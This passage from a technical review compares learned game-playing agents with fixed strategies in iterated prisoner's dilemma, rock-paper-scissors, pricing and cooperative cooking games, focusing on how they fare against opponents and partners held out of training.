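There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the lookup table, far too many to try them all. Harper and colleagues used evolutionary search for most designs. For the tables of probabilities, they used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate settings moves around the space of possibilities, each drawn towards the best setting it has found and the best the group has found. With both methods, they judged each candidate by its average score against the training pool.

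Some of the searches rediscovered known rules. With a memory of one round and no randomness, the best table was grim trigger. With slightly more memory, the search found Winner12, a table that other researchers had already published, in fewer than ten generations.

### Where the extra points came from

Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. The top three trained policies scored 2.955, 2.954 and 2.952 points a round, and the leading lookup table never finished below eighth. The best untrained strategy was DBS, which came 12th with 2.857. DBS keeps a model of its opponent and updates that model during the match.

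None of the top-scoring policies defects first. Like tit-for-tat, they earn 3 points a round from every opponent that also waits, so their advantage has to come from the other matches. The simplest of them shows how this works. It remembers one round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round (own move, opponent's move) | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained one-round policy | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |
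| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The important difference is in the third column. After a round in which the policy defects and its opponent cooperates, the policy defects again, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates. Against an opponent that moves at random, the policy cooperates in only about a fifth of rounds and averages roughly 2.70 points a round, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat.

Against always defect, the same policy again cooperates about a fifth of the time. It scores nothing in those rounds and averages 0.80 points a round, while tit-for-tat averages almost 1. The policy came tenth of 176 with an average of 2.901. It outscores tit-for-tat against random play but not against always defect, so its high rank depends on the tournament including enough opponents like random play.

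Harper and colleagues suggest that the trained policies may have become cooperative because several training opponents retaliate harshly. The probing policy described earlier, by contrast, learned to open with a defection because neither of its two training opponents punished one for long. When the pool includes grim trigger and similar strategies, an opening defection lowers the total score, so a search that maximises points will learn to avoid it.

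### How unfamiliar were the opponents?

Eleven trained policies of quite different designs finished above every hand-written strategy in the tournament. These results are the best evidence that trained agents do not generally score below fixed strategies.

But the trained policies had learned from a subset of the same library. Most of them trained on an earlier version, which lacked DBS and several other strategies in the tournament. The overlap was still large enough that the ranking mostly measures how well the policies play opponents they had practised against. Harper and colleagues showed that a broad pool can teach a small policy to handle well over a hundred kinds of opponent, which the narrow pools in the earlier examples could not do.

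The 272-strategy tournament gives some idea of how leading strategies perform against less familiar opponents. Knight and colleagues report each one's rank among the library's own strategies and its rank after Axelrod's programs joined.

| Strategy | Rank in the library's field | Rank with Axelrod's programs added |
|---|---|---|
| Trained lookup table | 1 | 1 |
| Trained state machine, 16 states | 4 | 6 |
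| Trained one-round policy | 9 | 11 |
| Trained one-round policy that also uses the first moves | 8 | 13 |
| Omega tit-for-tat (designed) | 12 | 3 |

Axelrod's programs made up less than a quarter of the combined field, and the library already had its own versions of a few of them. Still, adding them moved a designed strategy up nine places and several trained ones down. When these programs were nearly the whole field, as in the tournaments with one newcomer, no trained policy won. The trained policies' lead therefore shrinks as the share of Axelrod's programs grows. But the lookup table still came first in the combined field, so the lead survives a moderate change of opponents.

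*A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) describes a Q-learning agent trained against classic and heuristic strategies and rewarded for its own points and its advantage over the opponent. The resulting strategy, which bases each move on the previous two rounds, scored higher than nearly all the others in the study. This result has the same limit as the earlier work, because an agent trained against classic strategies should do well against them. It is better evidence for the value of training against a wide range of strategies than for success against unfamiliar ones.

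### When moves go wrong

Adding noise keeps the same opponents but changes how they behave, so it tests whether a policy learned something more durable than how those programs play without noise.

Tit-for-tat loses points in noisy matches because it retaliates against accidental defections. With a 5 per cent chance of error in every round, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round in a long match, while two generous ones who forgive a third of defections average about 2.86. Yet a version that forgives a third of defections did not reach the top 15 in the noisy tournament that Harper and colleagues ran. Forgiveness restores cooperation with a partner that tends to cooperate, but it also gives points away to opponents that keep defecting.

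The noisy tournament used the same 176 strategies with a 5 per cent chance of error. DBS won with 2.573 points a round. It is designed to work out whether an unexpected defection was an accident or a change of behaviour, which takes about six times as much computing time as the best state machine needs. With its default setting for expected noise, DBS does not win when only 1 per cent of moves go wrong.

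Harper and colleagues trained three of their designs twice, once with noise and once without, so the two versions of each can be compared directly. A dash means the strategy finished outside the top 15.

| Policy | Training | Points a round without noise | Points a round with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, five nodes | Without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Neural network, five nodes | With noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
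| State machine, 16 states | Without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| State machine, 16 states | With noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Table of 64 probabilities | Without noise | 2.938 | – |
| Table of 64 probabilities | With noise | – | 2.371 |
| Spiteful tit-for-tat | None (fixed) | – | 2.383 |

Training with noise raised the scores of the network and the state machine in noisy matches by more than it lowered them in clean ones. The state machine scored 0.033 points a round less in clean matches and 0.140 more in noisy ones. The network scored 0.048 less and 0.124 more. The network trained with noise won only 75 of its 175 noisy matches, while the one trained without noise won about 138, yet the one trained with noise scored more. Presumably it restored cooperation in many matches where the other settled into defecting.

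The table of probabilities is the exception. Even after training for these noisy conditions, it finished just below spiteful tit-for-tat, a simple variant that defects for good once its opponent has defected twice in a row. The difference is 0.012 points a round, or about 2.4 points in a 200-round match. Either could come out ahead in a single tournament, but over 50,000 repetitions the gap is far too consistent to be luck.

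Harper and colleagues think the tables' design was to blame. With noise, a defection in the last two rounds may be a mistake, a probe or a retaliation for someone else's mistake, and a table that records only a few moves cannot reliably tell these apart. The network can use its running totals, and the state machine can store information from earlier rounds in its state. The 64-entry lookup table that won the noise-free tournament has the same limitation and never trained with noise. It fell from first place to below 15th in the noisy tournament.

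Knight and colleagues also added noise to Axelrod's second tournament. With 1 per cent of moves flipped, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and many mid-table programs rose towards the top. The new winner cooperated 61 per cent of the time, a little less than the average player, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70 per cent of the time and finished below Borufsen's program in tenth place. In the field of 272, the best of Axelrod's programs ranked 16th without noise, fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent. With enough noise, then, a fixed program from 1980 overtook most of the trained policies. Knight and colleagues warn that even this comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs had they known about the noise.

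### Thousands of random fields

A single tournament ranks strategies against only one field. In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies in the library. For each strategy, they recorded the share of rivals that finished ahead of it and took the median over all its tournaments of a given type. The results below cover matches of fixed length, matches with up to 10 per cent noise, matches with up to a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and matches with both noise and a chance of ending. A dash again means the strategy ranked outside the top 15.

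| Strategy | Fixed length | Noise | Random ending | Noise and random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine trained with noise | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| State machine trained without noise | 1.0% | 7.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Lookup table trained without noise | 1.1% | – | 4.9% | – |
| Spiteful tit-for-tat | – | 5.1% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| Grim trigger | – | – | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Tit-for-tat | – | – | – | – |

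The state machine trained with noise is the only one of the 195 strategies to make the top 15 in all four types of tournament. Trained policies took ten of the top 15 places in fixed-length tournaments, but only one when matches had both noise and a random ending. Grim trigger, which the simplest training run had rediscovered, did better in those noisy, random-ending tournaments than the lookup table with 64 entries. There were only 117 tournaments of that type, so the exact order is less certain than for the others.

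DBS has a median of 0 per cent in noisy tournaments, which means only that it won at least half of them. The paper's table incorrectly presents this as a win in every tournament.

These tournaments drew their entrants from the same library as the training opponents, so they mostly vary the mix of opponents and the rules of the match. They do not test the trained policies on a new population. The policies performed well when the mix changed but much less well when the rules changed.

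Glynatsi and colleagues also looked for properties that winners share and revised Axelrod's advice. They still recommend never defecting first if matches are long or free of noise. They recommend quick retaliation in short matches and generosity in noisy ones. They drop his rule against envy, because successful strategies tend to be a little envious and exploit opponents that allow it. They also drop his rule against complicated strategies, because these often win. Finally, they recommend that a strategy adapt to its surroundings. In most types of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average player in its field.

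This last finding may explain why tit-for-tat succeeded early on, since copying its opponents makes it cooperate about as often as they do. By contrast, zero-determinant strategies designed to exploit every opponent tend to fail because they can't return to mutual cooperation when they meet a strong one.

These properties are only correlated with success, though, and some are hard to use as advice. A strategy's cooperation rate depends on how its opponents respond, so a designer can't set it directly to the field's average. Tit-for-tat comes close to that average automatically and still misses the top 15 in all of the tournament types. The evidence on generosity is also mixed. Winners tended to cooperate about half the time after an opponent had defected on them, but across all strategies, more cooperation in that situation went with a worse rank in every type of tournament. The second result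 covers both naive cooperators and skilful forgivers, and a linear regression can't separate them.

Strategies that cooperated more tended to rank higher in fixed-length tournaments (the correlation between cooperation and success was 0.32) but lower in noisy ones (−0.30). A learner trained only in matches without noise would therefore learn to cooperate too much for noisy ones, even against the same opponents.

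## Repeated rock-paper-scissors: learned agents against 43 programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy can score badly because it plays badly or because its opponents won't cooperate. Rock-paper-scissors has a simpler reference point, which is random play. A player who picks each move with probability one third wins, ties and loses equally often, even against an opponent who knows the plan, so the average is (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0 points a round. No strategy can guarantee more than zero, because the opponent might also be playing at random. The baseline gap to random play is therefore the policy's own mean score, and a policy with a negative mean would have done better by choosing at random.

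Random play also scores zero on average against a program that always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would score 1,000 points in a 1,000-round match. A good policy has to find such weaknesses without becoming predictable itself.

### The programs

Lanctot and colleagues' benchmark uses 43 programs from two competitions, held in September 1999 and July 2000 according to the International Computer Games Association. Twenty-five were entries, and the other 18 were simple opponents from the standard set of the organiser, Billings, who called them "dummy bots". Entrants knew that some opponents would be weak. Every program could use the full history of the match but had no information about which opponent it was facing.

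One of the simple programs always plays rock, another rotates through the three moves, and a third takes its moves from the digits of pi. A slightly more capable one plays whatever beats its opponent's most frequent move.

The strongest programs predict their opponents' moves and adapt during the match. Iocaine Powder, Dan Egnor's winner of the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next move, for example from how often each move has come up or from what followed similar stretches of play. If a prediction is rock, the program can play paper. But an opponent that expects paper will play scissors, which makes rock the better reply, and the reasoning can continue. Iocaine Powder builds six such strategies from each prediction and plays the one that has worked best so far. Greenberg, Andrzej Nagorko's winner of the second competition, adds more predictors to this design.

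### Practising against a learning copy

Lanctot and colleagues trained several standard learners, each against a second learner of the same type, for 700,000 to a million matches. They then tested the learners against the 43 programs. The last column below gives the within-population exploitability, which is the most that any one program won from the learner on average.

| Policy | Mean score a match | Exploitability |
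|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Q-learning, memory of 1 round | −531 | 995 |
| Q-learning, 3 rounds | −281 | 911 |
| Q-learning, 5 rounds | −90 | 406 |
| Q-learning, 10 rounds | −0.5 | 9 |
| Deep Q-learning | −194 | 693 |
| Boltzmann deep Q-learning, temperature 0.1 | −125 | 516 |
| The same, temperature 0.5 | −20 | 164 |
| The same, temperature 1 | 18 | 52 |
| The same, temperature 2 | 13 | 11 |
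| Uniform random | 0 | 9 |

Random play's exploitability of 9 is noise, since its total in one match has a standard deviation of about 26 points. The shortfalls at the top of the table are far too large to be noise. The agent with one round of memory scored only 79 points more than a player who always chooses rock.

In each situation, Q-learning picks the move with the highest estimated value. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy makes all three moves equally good, so the differences between their estimates are meaningless, but the agent still follows them and ends up with a nearly fixed reply to each situation. A one-round policy of this kind has an opening move and nine replies, one for each possible previous round. If an opponent lost one round to learn each of these ten moves, it would still win the other 990 rounds and finish 980 points ahead. One of the 43 programs did better,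 winning by an average of 995 points.

Training didn't correct the problem because the learning copy was a poor substitute for an opponent like Iocaine Powder. The copy remembered only as many rounds as the agent did, and it changed its estimates slowly. With the learning rate that worked best, each new result moved an estimate by only 2 per cent of the difference between the two. An agent could therefore repeat itself many times before the copy learned to exploit the repetition, whereas Iocaine Powder looks for patterns from the start of every match.

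The Boltzmann rows support this explanation. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values with a neural network. The Boltzmann version gives each move a probability proportional to exp(Q/η), where Q is the move's estimated value and η is the temperature. If one move's estimate is half a point above another's, the agent is about 148 times as likely to choose it at temperature 0.1, but only 1.3 times as likely at temperature 2. The losses disappear as the temperature rises. Temperature also affects training, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it strongly suggests that predictability causes the losses.

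With ten rounds of memory, the agent probably scored near zero because it had learned very little, so its improvement over agents with shorter memory doesn't show that it had learned to play well. Ten rounds allow 9¹⁰ possible situations, or about 3.5 billion. A million matches contain only a billion rounds, so the agent can't have met more than about 29 per cent of those situations. In the rest, its three estimates are still tied, and an agent that breaks ties at random will play randomly there. Its scores are almost the same as those of uniform random play.

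Much longer memories didn't help either. Lanctot and colleagues gave network-based learners 100 or 1,000 rounds of memory and trained them for 12 days. Many runs dropped to an aggregate score (mean score minus exploitability) of about −1,600, roughly the same as always playing rock, and never recovered.

### An error in the published scores

Lanctot and colleagues give the ten-round Q-learning agent an aggregate score of 8.10 and describe it as the best of their baseline learners. The aggregate is the mean minus the exploitability, so it should be −0.52 − 8.62 = −9.14. Adding the two numbers gives the published 8.10. With the correction, the Boltzmann agent at temperature 2 has the best aggregate in the table above, at 1.55.

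A two-page 2024 summary by Lanctot and colleagues repeats the figure of 8.10. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same programs, lists −9.1 instead and notes that this is lower than the score of a random program. But the 2023 paper gives random play an aggregate of −0.96 in one set of measurements and −9.31 in another, so the agent and random play are effectively level.

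### The same learner with a different training pool

IMPALA is a reinforcement learning method, used here with a recurrent network that can carry information from one round to the next. When Lanctot and colleagues trained an IMPALA agent against another IMPALA agent, its best mean score against the programs was about 16 points a match. When they trained it against the programs themselves, choosing one at random for each match, it reached about 220. They tuned the settings separately for the two experiments, but most of the difference must come from the training opponents.

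To find out how much of that 220 depended on having trained against the same opponents, they trained IMPALA on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, using 50 different splits. The agents averaged 120 to 130 points against the held-out programs, a drop of more than 40 per cent but still far above random play. Unfamiliar opponents lowered these agents' scores much less than the Q-learners', presumably because the 33 training programs included many kinds of pattern and many ways of exploiting patterns in an opponent's play.

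Some of the held-out programs may have been near-copies of programs in the training set. Marble and Granite differ by no more than a point in both mean score and exploitability, as do Piedra and Sweetrock. When Granite was held out, there was a 79 per cent chance that Marble was in the training set. The agent would probably score lower against programs unrelated to these 43.

Lanctot and colleagues improved the held-out scores by also training the network to identify its current opponent. This added 11 to 16 points a match, even though the held-out programs weren't among the possible answers. Learning to tell known opponents apart seems to have made the network respond to features of play that unknown opponents share.

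Lanctot and colleagues also used behaviour cloning to see how predictable the programs were. They trained a network to predict the moves of 30 programs in matches among them. Its accuracy was about 69 per cent in matches among those 30 and 56 per cent in matches among the other 13, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Most of the drop came from predicting programs the network hadn't trained on. When a program it had trained on played one it hadn't, it still predicted the first program's moves correctly 67 per cent of the time.

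The network's 56 per cent accuracy was measured on matches it did not play in. It might not hold for a player who acts on the predictions, because that player produces a pattern of its own, which the stronger programs can detect and exploit. If the accuracy did hold and the errors were spread evenly, a player who always countered the predicted move would gain about 335 points a match, more than any program in the field averages.

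### Learning during the match

Some of the agents that did well had no training at all before a match. They used regret minimisation, a family of algorithms that adjust their play as the match goes on. The regret for a move a is the number of extra points the agent would have earned so far by playing a in every round:

regret(a) = Σ [u(a, oₜ) − u(mₜ, oₜ)]

Here oₜ is the opponent's move in round t, mₜ is the agent's own move, and u gives the agent's points. The simplest algorithm, regret matching, plays each move with probability proportional to its regret and ignores moves with negative regret. Suppose the agent opens with scissors and loses to rock. Paper would have scored 2 points more and rock 1 point more, so in round 2 the agent plays paper with probability two thirds and rock with probability one third. If it plays paper and the opponent repeats rock, paper becomes the only move with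 positive regret, so the agent plays it again.

These algorithms keep the average regret per round close to zero in a long match, so their worst-case average score is almost as good as that of random play. In every round, one of the three moves would win, one would tie and one would lose. The total scores for always playing rock, paper or scissors therefore add up to zero, and the best of the three can't be negative. An agent with low average regret scores close to that best total or above it, so it can't average far below zero per round against any opponent.

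Lanctot and colleagues tested four such algorithms with different amounts of information about recent rounds. The ranges cover the four algorithms.

| Information used | Mean score a match | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 to 67 | 22 to 35 |
| Separate learner for each possible previous round | 165 to 178 | 48 to 91 |
| Separate learner for each possible pair of previous rounds | 171 to 175 | 100 to 155 |
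| Six simple rules based on the previous round | 157 to 165 | 16 to 24 |

Looking back two rounds instead of one barely changed the mean but made the agents easier to exploit. Each of the 81 possible pairs of rounds has its own learner, which gets an average of only about 12 rounds of data per match. The six rules avoid splitting the data this way because a single learner uses every round to learn which rules to follow. The rules suggest the opponent's last move, the agent's own last move, or a move that beats or loses to one of these.

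The best of these agents averaged 165 points, compared with IMPALA's 120 to 130 against held-out programs, and had an exploitability of 16. The comparison is fair because each program was equally likely to be held out, so the average over many splits estimates a mean over all 43. Adapting within the match produced a higher score here than long training on similar opponents.

These agents also differ from learners trained only to avoid being exploited, because they adapt to their opponents. R-NaD, the method behind an agent that plays the board game Stratego at human level, searches for an equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can exploit. With one round of memory, it was hard to beat, with an exploitability of 20 to 40, but it gained nothing from the weak programs and its mean score was slightly below zero.

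### PopRL and the best programs

PopRL mixes the 43 programs with a learning copy. It combines IMPALA with the task of identifying the opponent, and the copy counts as a 44th possible answer.

| Policy | How it was made | Mean score a match | Exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Written by hand | 288 | 3.7 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder | Written by hand | 255 | 5.0 | 250 |
| PopRL | Trained on the 43 programs and a copy | 258 | 11.0 | 247 |
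| Best regret minimiser | Learns only during the match | 165 | 16.3 | 149 |

PopRL scored slightly more than Iocaine Powder on average, but it didn't beat either of the top two programs in direct matches. Unlike those programs, it had trained against every opponent in the test, and Lanctot and colleagues chose its best settings by its scores against those same opponents. They report no results for PopRL against opponents held out of training. Given how much IMPALA's score fell against unfamiliar programs, PopRL's score would probably drop well below 258 too.

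### Later results

The learning methods in the 2023 benchmark were already several years old. Deep Q-learning dates from 2013 and IMPALA from 2018. The benchmark also included Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, which predicted the opponent's next move from the match history and averaged 201 points with an exploitability of 46. Current systems may do much better.

However, the same basic failure has also occurred with a more elaborate training method. Hennes and colleagues used policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds its own pool of opponents. At each step, it finds an equilibrium mixture of the policies in the pool, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, and adds the new policy to the pool. With IMPALA as the learner, the final mixture averaged −109 points against the 43 programs, and one program won an average of 423 points a match against it. Training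 against a varied pool doesn't guarantee protection from outside opponents if the same learner produced every policy in the pool.

They then kept the same procedure but had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each new policy as a computer program. The version with the best balance of scores averaged 160 points with an exploitability of 38, although it hadn't trained against the 43 programs either. So training without the test opponents doesn't always lead to losses. The policies could track an opponent's habits during a match, as the old competition winners do. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training text probably included strategies for this game, which gave it an advantage over IMPALA.

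A stronger search for new policies with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly alters programs and keeps the better ones, reduced exploitability to 25, but the mean score was only 50. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak policies drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so the search gains less and less from exploiting weak opponents. When the model received no information about the policies in the pool, the mean was 135, but one program won an average of 614 points a match against the resulting agent.

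The best of many runs had a mean of 238, which would have placed its policy between second and third in the field, but the same setup averaged 168 over five runs. The policy combines 32 predictors and quickly shifts to relying on those that have been right recently.

Hennes and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a small poker game played for 100 hands. The PSRO agent with IMPALA averaged 13 points against three opponents, while a fixed equilibrium strategy averaged 40 and scored higher against each of them. The equilibrium strategy is a harder baseline to beat than random play in rock-paper-scissors because, unlike random play, it profits from opponents' mistakes.

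A high mean on the rock-paper-scissors benchmark can depend on a few very weak programs. Hennes and colleagues repeated the Chinchilla experiment with Gemma 3, a newer language model with 27 billion parameters, and it averaged 193 points. Five of the simple programs, including the one that always plays rock, accounted for 59 per cent of its total. Against the other 38 it averaged about 90 points, and it lost on average to 18 of the 43.

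## Experiments with opponents and partners held out of training

A policy can finish low in a tournament because it learned badly, because its design limits it, or because its opponents were unfamiliar. A single ranking can't separate these causes, since the entrants usually differ in all three respects. To separate them in a held-out experiment, researchers train several policies for the same game, with the same learning method and the same amount of practice, and change only the opponents or partners they train with. Every policy then plays the same set of opponents or partners, none of which were used in training. If the scores differ consistently, the training pool is the reason.

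A drop from the training score to the held-out score is harder to interpret than the baseline gap, because the new opponents may be tougher. Always defect isn't trained, so it can't overfit, but its score also falls when its opponents retaliate. The baseline gap avoids this problem because it compares the agent with a fixed strategy that faces the same held-out opponents. The two measures can also disagree. In rock-paper-scissors, agents lost more than 40 per cent of their training score against programs they had never met, but still scored far above random play. Many held-out experiments report only the drop.

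### Partners from another training run

The smallest possible change is to swap the training partner for one made in exactly the same way. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in small grid-world games and repeated the training with different random numbers. They then paired agents from different runs and measured the proportional loss, which they call joint-policy correlation:

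loss = (D − O) / D

In laser tag, where an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with its beam, agents had a mean score of 30.44 with the partner they trained with and 20.03 with partners from other runs, a loss of 34.2 per cent. The partners from other runs were trained by the same method, so they were no better or worse on average than the original partners. The agents had learned habits that suited one particular partner. There was little or no loss in two other games, one about gathering apples and one about both agents reaching their destinations, presumably because a good policy in those games depends less on what the other agent does.

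These figures compare agents with their own training scores. No fixed strategy played in the same matches, so we can't tell whether a simple rule would have done better than 20.03.

Economists have found the same weakness in pricing software. Two learning programs that set prices for competing firms can learn to keep prices high, which economists call algorithmic collusion. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports that this collusion consistently broke down once the programs left their training environment, and that further iterations did not restore it. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), rematched programs in earlier experiments by Calvano and colleagues did coordinate again, but only after tens of thousands of further periods, during which the firms would have been losing profit.

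Giving the programs less information can help them keep colluding in tests. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, programs that saw only their own past price, and not their rival's, could do this under some settings. They had fewer ways to adapt to one particular rival. But such a program can't retaliate when a rival undercuts it.

The breakdown of collusion is again measured against a training score, so it doesn't show that the programs earned less than a firm with a fixed price would have. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* also tests each trained program against nine scripted strategies and against programs from other runs. A separate 50-period test uses three rivals: grim trigger, a firm that always charges the competitive price, and one that always charges the monopoly price. Matches start at a cooperative price so that grim trigger begins by cooperating. A program that has learned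 how rivals punish price cuts should treat these three differently.

### Three rounds with an unknown partner

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applied the held-out design to the prisoner's dilemma. Ad hoc teamwork means working with partners one has never met. Each match lasts three rounds, and mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points instead of the usual 3. The other payoffs are unchanged.

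They wrote nine partners for training. Three are always cooperate, always defect and uniform random play. Two are tit-for-tat and a version of it that opens with defection. Another two play the opposite of the opponent's last move, one opening with cooperation and one with defection. The last two are grim trigger and its mirror image, which defects until it sees the opponent cooperate. Each training method used these partners differently:

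- Self-play ignored them, and the agent met only copies of itself.
- Fictitious play also ignored them, and the agent met earlier versions of itself.
- Population best response gave equal weight to ten scenarios, the nine partners and a copy of the agent.
- Maximin utility used the same ten scenarios but kept shifting weight to those in which the agent scored least.
- Minimax regret shifted weight to the scenarios with the largest regret, which is the best score anyone could get in a scenario minus the agent's own score.

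The maximin method looks for a solution of

max over π, min over β, of Σ β(σ) U(π, σ)

where β(σ) is the weight on scenario σ and U(π, σ) is the policy's score there. When the agent meets its own copy, U is the average of the two players' scores.

For the test, Villin and colleagues drew 512 new partners, each close to one of the nine training partners. In any situation, a new partner's probability of cooperating differs from the original's by less than 0.25. A held-out version of tit-for-tat might therefore fail to copy its opponent's move almost 25 per cent of the time. The test is fairly mild because the new partners are only noisy versions of the training partners. The table gives total points over three rounds.

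| Policy | Mean, original ten scenarios | Mean, held-out | Lowest, original | Lowest, held-out | Largest regret, original | Largest regret, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 2.26 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 4.35 |
| Population best response | 8.54 | 8.07 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 6.33 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 10.56 | 9.96 |
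| Self-play | 7.25 | 6.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 10.19 | 9.65 |
| Random | 7.40 | 7.47 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 5.50 | 5.20 |

Self-play and fictitious play both scored about a point less than random play with the held-out partners. Random play's mean score hardly changed between the original and held-out partners, so the new partners were no harder overall. The two agents also scored below random play in the original scenarios, but they had not trained with those nine partners either, which makes the result less surprising.

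The self-play agent's worst-case figures suggest that it did badly because it cooperated almost regardless of what its partner did. Its lowest score was 0.47 and its largest regret was 10.19, close to the 0 and 11 that a player who always cooperates would have in the original scenarios. In training, it was rewarded with the average of its own score and its copy's, which made mutual cooperation the best outcome, and a cooperating copy never gave it a reason to retaliate. The cooperating clone also lacked experience with partners that gave it a reason to retaliate.

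Villin and colleagues score only one fixed rule, random play, but they describe the partners in enough detail to work out the scores of other fixed rules by hand.

| Fixed strategy | Mean, original ten scenarios | Mean, held-out (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 7.6 | 8.1 to 8.6 |
| Grim trigger | 8.0 to 8.4 | 7.4 to 8.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7.8 to 8.2 | 7.2 to 7.8 |
| Always cooperate | 7.4 | 6.4 to 6.9 |

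The middle column gives ranges because it is unclear whether the mirror-image partner keeps cooperating once it has started. The estimates in the last column also assume that the 512 partners are spread evenly over the nine types, with an average error rate between zero and a quarter. The same method gives random play a score of 7.5 on both sets, compared with the published 7.40 and 7.47, so differences of about 0.1 mean little.

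Over only three rounds with the held-out partners, the self-play agent earned roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points less than tit-for-tat would have. This negative baseline gap came from not training with the nine partners, since the agents that did train with them had no such gap. But retaliation has little time to improve a player's score in a three-round match, which is why always defect does so well here. The fixed strategies would rank differently in a longer match.

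In *To be a fast adaptive learner*, Cheng and Tang (2021) trained agents on some strategies from the Axelrod library and tested them on others, in matches of 50 rounds. They report only each agent's margin over its opponent. A policy-gradient agent led its training opponents by 1.199 points a round and the new ones by 1.091. A Q-learning agent with a memory of two rounds trailed its training opponents by 1.022 points a round and the new ones by 1.055. Tit-for-tat can't finish more than five points behind its opponent, so its margin in these matches is never worse than −0.1 a round. The Q-learner fell well below that against both groups, so unfamiliar strategies were not the main problem.

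### Cooking with people and their clones

Self-play works well in some competitive games, including Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this success doesn't carry over to cooperation, and illustrate the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 3 points, the human blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch that could give both players 8 points, the human blunders, and both get 1. The argument depends on the agent playing the competitive game safely. The rock-paper-scissors learners did not play safely, and they lost heavily to opponents they had not trained against.

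To test the idea, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 shared points, repeating this as often as they can in 400 time steps. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They cloned the players in one half to make a training partner and the players in the other half to make a stand-in for a human during tests.

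Agents trained through self-play or in a population of similar agents scored very well with partners like themselves. Their scores fell sharply when they were paired with the stand-in human, and they struggled to match a plain clone of human play in the same role. An agent trained for reward with the first clone as its partner did better.

Part of the drop in score came from having a less skilled partner. To account for this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the stand-in partner to estimate how much a pair including that partner could score. The self-play agents also scored far below that estimate. With real people, the pattern was the same but weaker.

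The baseline is a clone, a learned policy rather than a fixed strategy. It was never trained for reward, yet agents that were could barely match it. The clone did have the advantage of learning from exactly the kind of player it would meet.

Human clones are an imperfect substitute for people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how clones and people divided the work, measured by each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions placed in pots. The clones' shares covered only part of the range seen in people, so an agent that does well with clones may still fail with some people.

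*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only CoMeDi, an agent trained with partners that used deliberately different conventions, scored higher. When the choice of convention mattered, the ordinary self-play convention was suitable about half the time, so an agent also had to know others. The evidence is fairly weak because the p-value was 0.045 and the study tested several agents.

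### Random cooks and trained ones

Villin and colleagues also trained agents in two kitchens from Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar players. They trained the agents with one set of background partners and tested them with another that differed only in its random seeds. The last column of the table gives scores with Melting Pot's own test partners, including scores that Melting Pot's developers published for three of their own agents under slightly different conditions.

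| Policy | Training partners | Held-out partners | Melting Pot partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 195.7 | 273.8 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 172.2 | 206.8 |
| Population best response | 209.7 | 151.4 | 171.8 |
| Fictitious play | 129.9 | 152.2 | 121.5 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 117.4 | 101.2 |
| OPRE (published agent) | – | – | 102.3 |
| Actor-critic (published agent) | – | – | 82.4 |
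| V-MPO (published agent) | – | – | 78.6 |
| Random | 42.8 | 32.2 | 60.6 |

Every trained agent averaged more than random play, but the published agents, after a billion steps of training, beat random play by only 18 to 42 points, about one or two soups. In its worst scenario, the actor-critic agent scored zero, the same as random play. Random play is a weak baseline in a kitchen, where a delivery takes a long chain of correct moves. These results don't include a scripted cook, which would be a better counterpart to tit-for-tat.

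Random play was much harder to beat in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026). In-context reinforcement learning trains a model once and then keeps its parameters fixed. The model is supposed to adapt to unknown partners by reading the history of its current interaction. Jing and colleagues tested this in a harder version of *Overcooked* in which each cook sees only a small area, recipes change, and a wrong delivery loses points.

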